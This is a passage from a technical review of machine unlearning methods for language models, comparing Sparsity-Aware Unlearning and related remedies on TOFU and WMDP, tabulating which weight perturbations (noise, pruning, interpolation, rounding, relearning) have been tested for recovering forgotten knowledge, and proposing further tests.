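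CBFT is the only one of the three that directly targets partial reversion. If it worked on a language model, averaging the unlearned model equally with the original would produce a broken model instead of one that recalls the forget set. That would prevent accidental recovery through merging, but a tester would have to record that the merge destroyed the model, not that the forgetting survived.

Random Noise Augmentation adds noise to activations, not weights, on retain-set queries during unlearning. It aims to stop the unlearned model from answering harmless questions badly when they contain words from the forget set. Success at this would not show that forgotten answers stay hidden when the weights change.

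### Allowing for pruning in advance

Sparsity-Aware Unlearning (SAU), the method introduced in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, restricts unlearning to weights that pruning has kept. It first calculates a saliency $S_i$ for each weight, the average squared gradient of the loss on the forget set. Only the 30% of surviving weights with the highest saliency in each layer receive updates. SAU then multiplies each of those updates by

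$$1 + a\,\frac{S_i}{\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} S_j}\sum_{j\ \text{pruned}} S_j$$

with $a = 0.1$, to make up for the weights that pruning removed.

The second step probably does very little. At 50% sparsity, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 million remaining weights, so each gets on average a hundred-millionth of the pruned saliency. The paper's experiments also use AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, and this cancels almost any constant multiplier. Yet the paper reports that this step raised GradDiff's utility from 0.47 to 0.62, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

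These are the results for a tenth of TOFU after 50% magnitude pruning, with a higher forgetting score meaning that the model has forgotten more:

| Method | Forgetting score without SAU | With SAU | Utility without SAU | With SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| UNDIAL | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SatImp | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

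Only GradDiff forgot more with SAU. The other three methods gained utility but forgot slightly less, and their utility stayed below the usual cut-off of 0.56. SAU did better on WMDP, where it lowered accuracy on the biology questions by four to six points for all four methods and raised MMLU by three to seven.

These gains do not show that forgetting survives pruning, because neither the paper's algorithm nor its diagram includes pruning after SAU. The algorithm applies SAU to a pruned model. The diagram adds a round of unlearning before the pruning, so SAU is a second round and should improve forgetting anyway. A developer who releases a sparse model could still benefit from unlearning it last, but someone else could prune it again.

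### Which perturbations have been tried

A dash means that the papers discussed here report no such test.

| Method | Noise | Pruning | Interpolation with the original | Rounding | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, randomized smoothing | Loss plots only | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint averaging | Loss plots only | – | – | – | Yes |
| SAUL | – | – | – | – | – |
| signAdam, zeroth-order, hybrid | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
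| Weight Distortion | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Weight Dist Reg, CBFT | – | – | To look for barriers | Yes | Yes |
| SAU | – | Before the final unlearning | – | – | – |

The missing tests would need little computing time. A tester could apply unlearning to the same model with and without a remedy, match the two versions on forgetting and utility, and then test both with weight noise, pruning and interpolation. A third version, trained without the remedy but at a higher learning rate until its $\Delta$ is as long as that of the version with the remedy, would show whether distance alone explains any difference.

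Pruning is a good place to start because recovery reached 99% for GradDiff at 20% sparsity in the 8-billion-weight project, so a useful remedy would have plenty of room to show an effect. For noise, the remedy should raise the $\sigma$ at which answers begin to return without lowering the $\sigma$ at which utility collapses. For reversion, it should make recovery start at a larger $r$.
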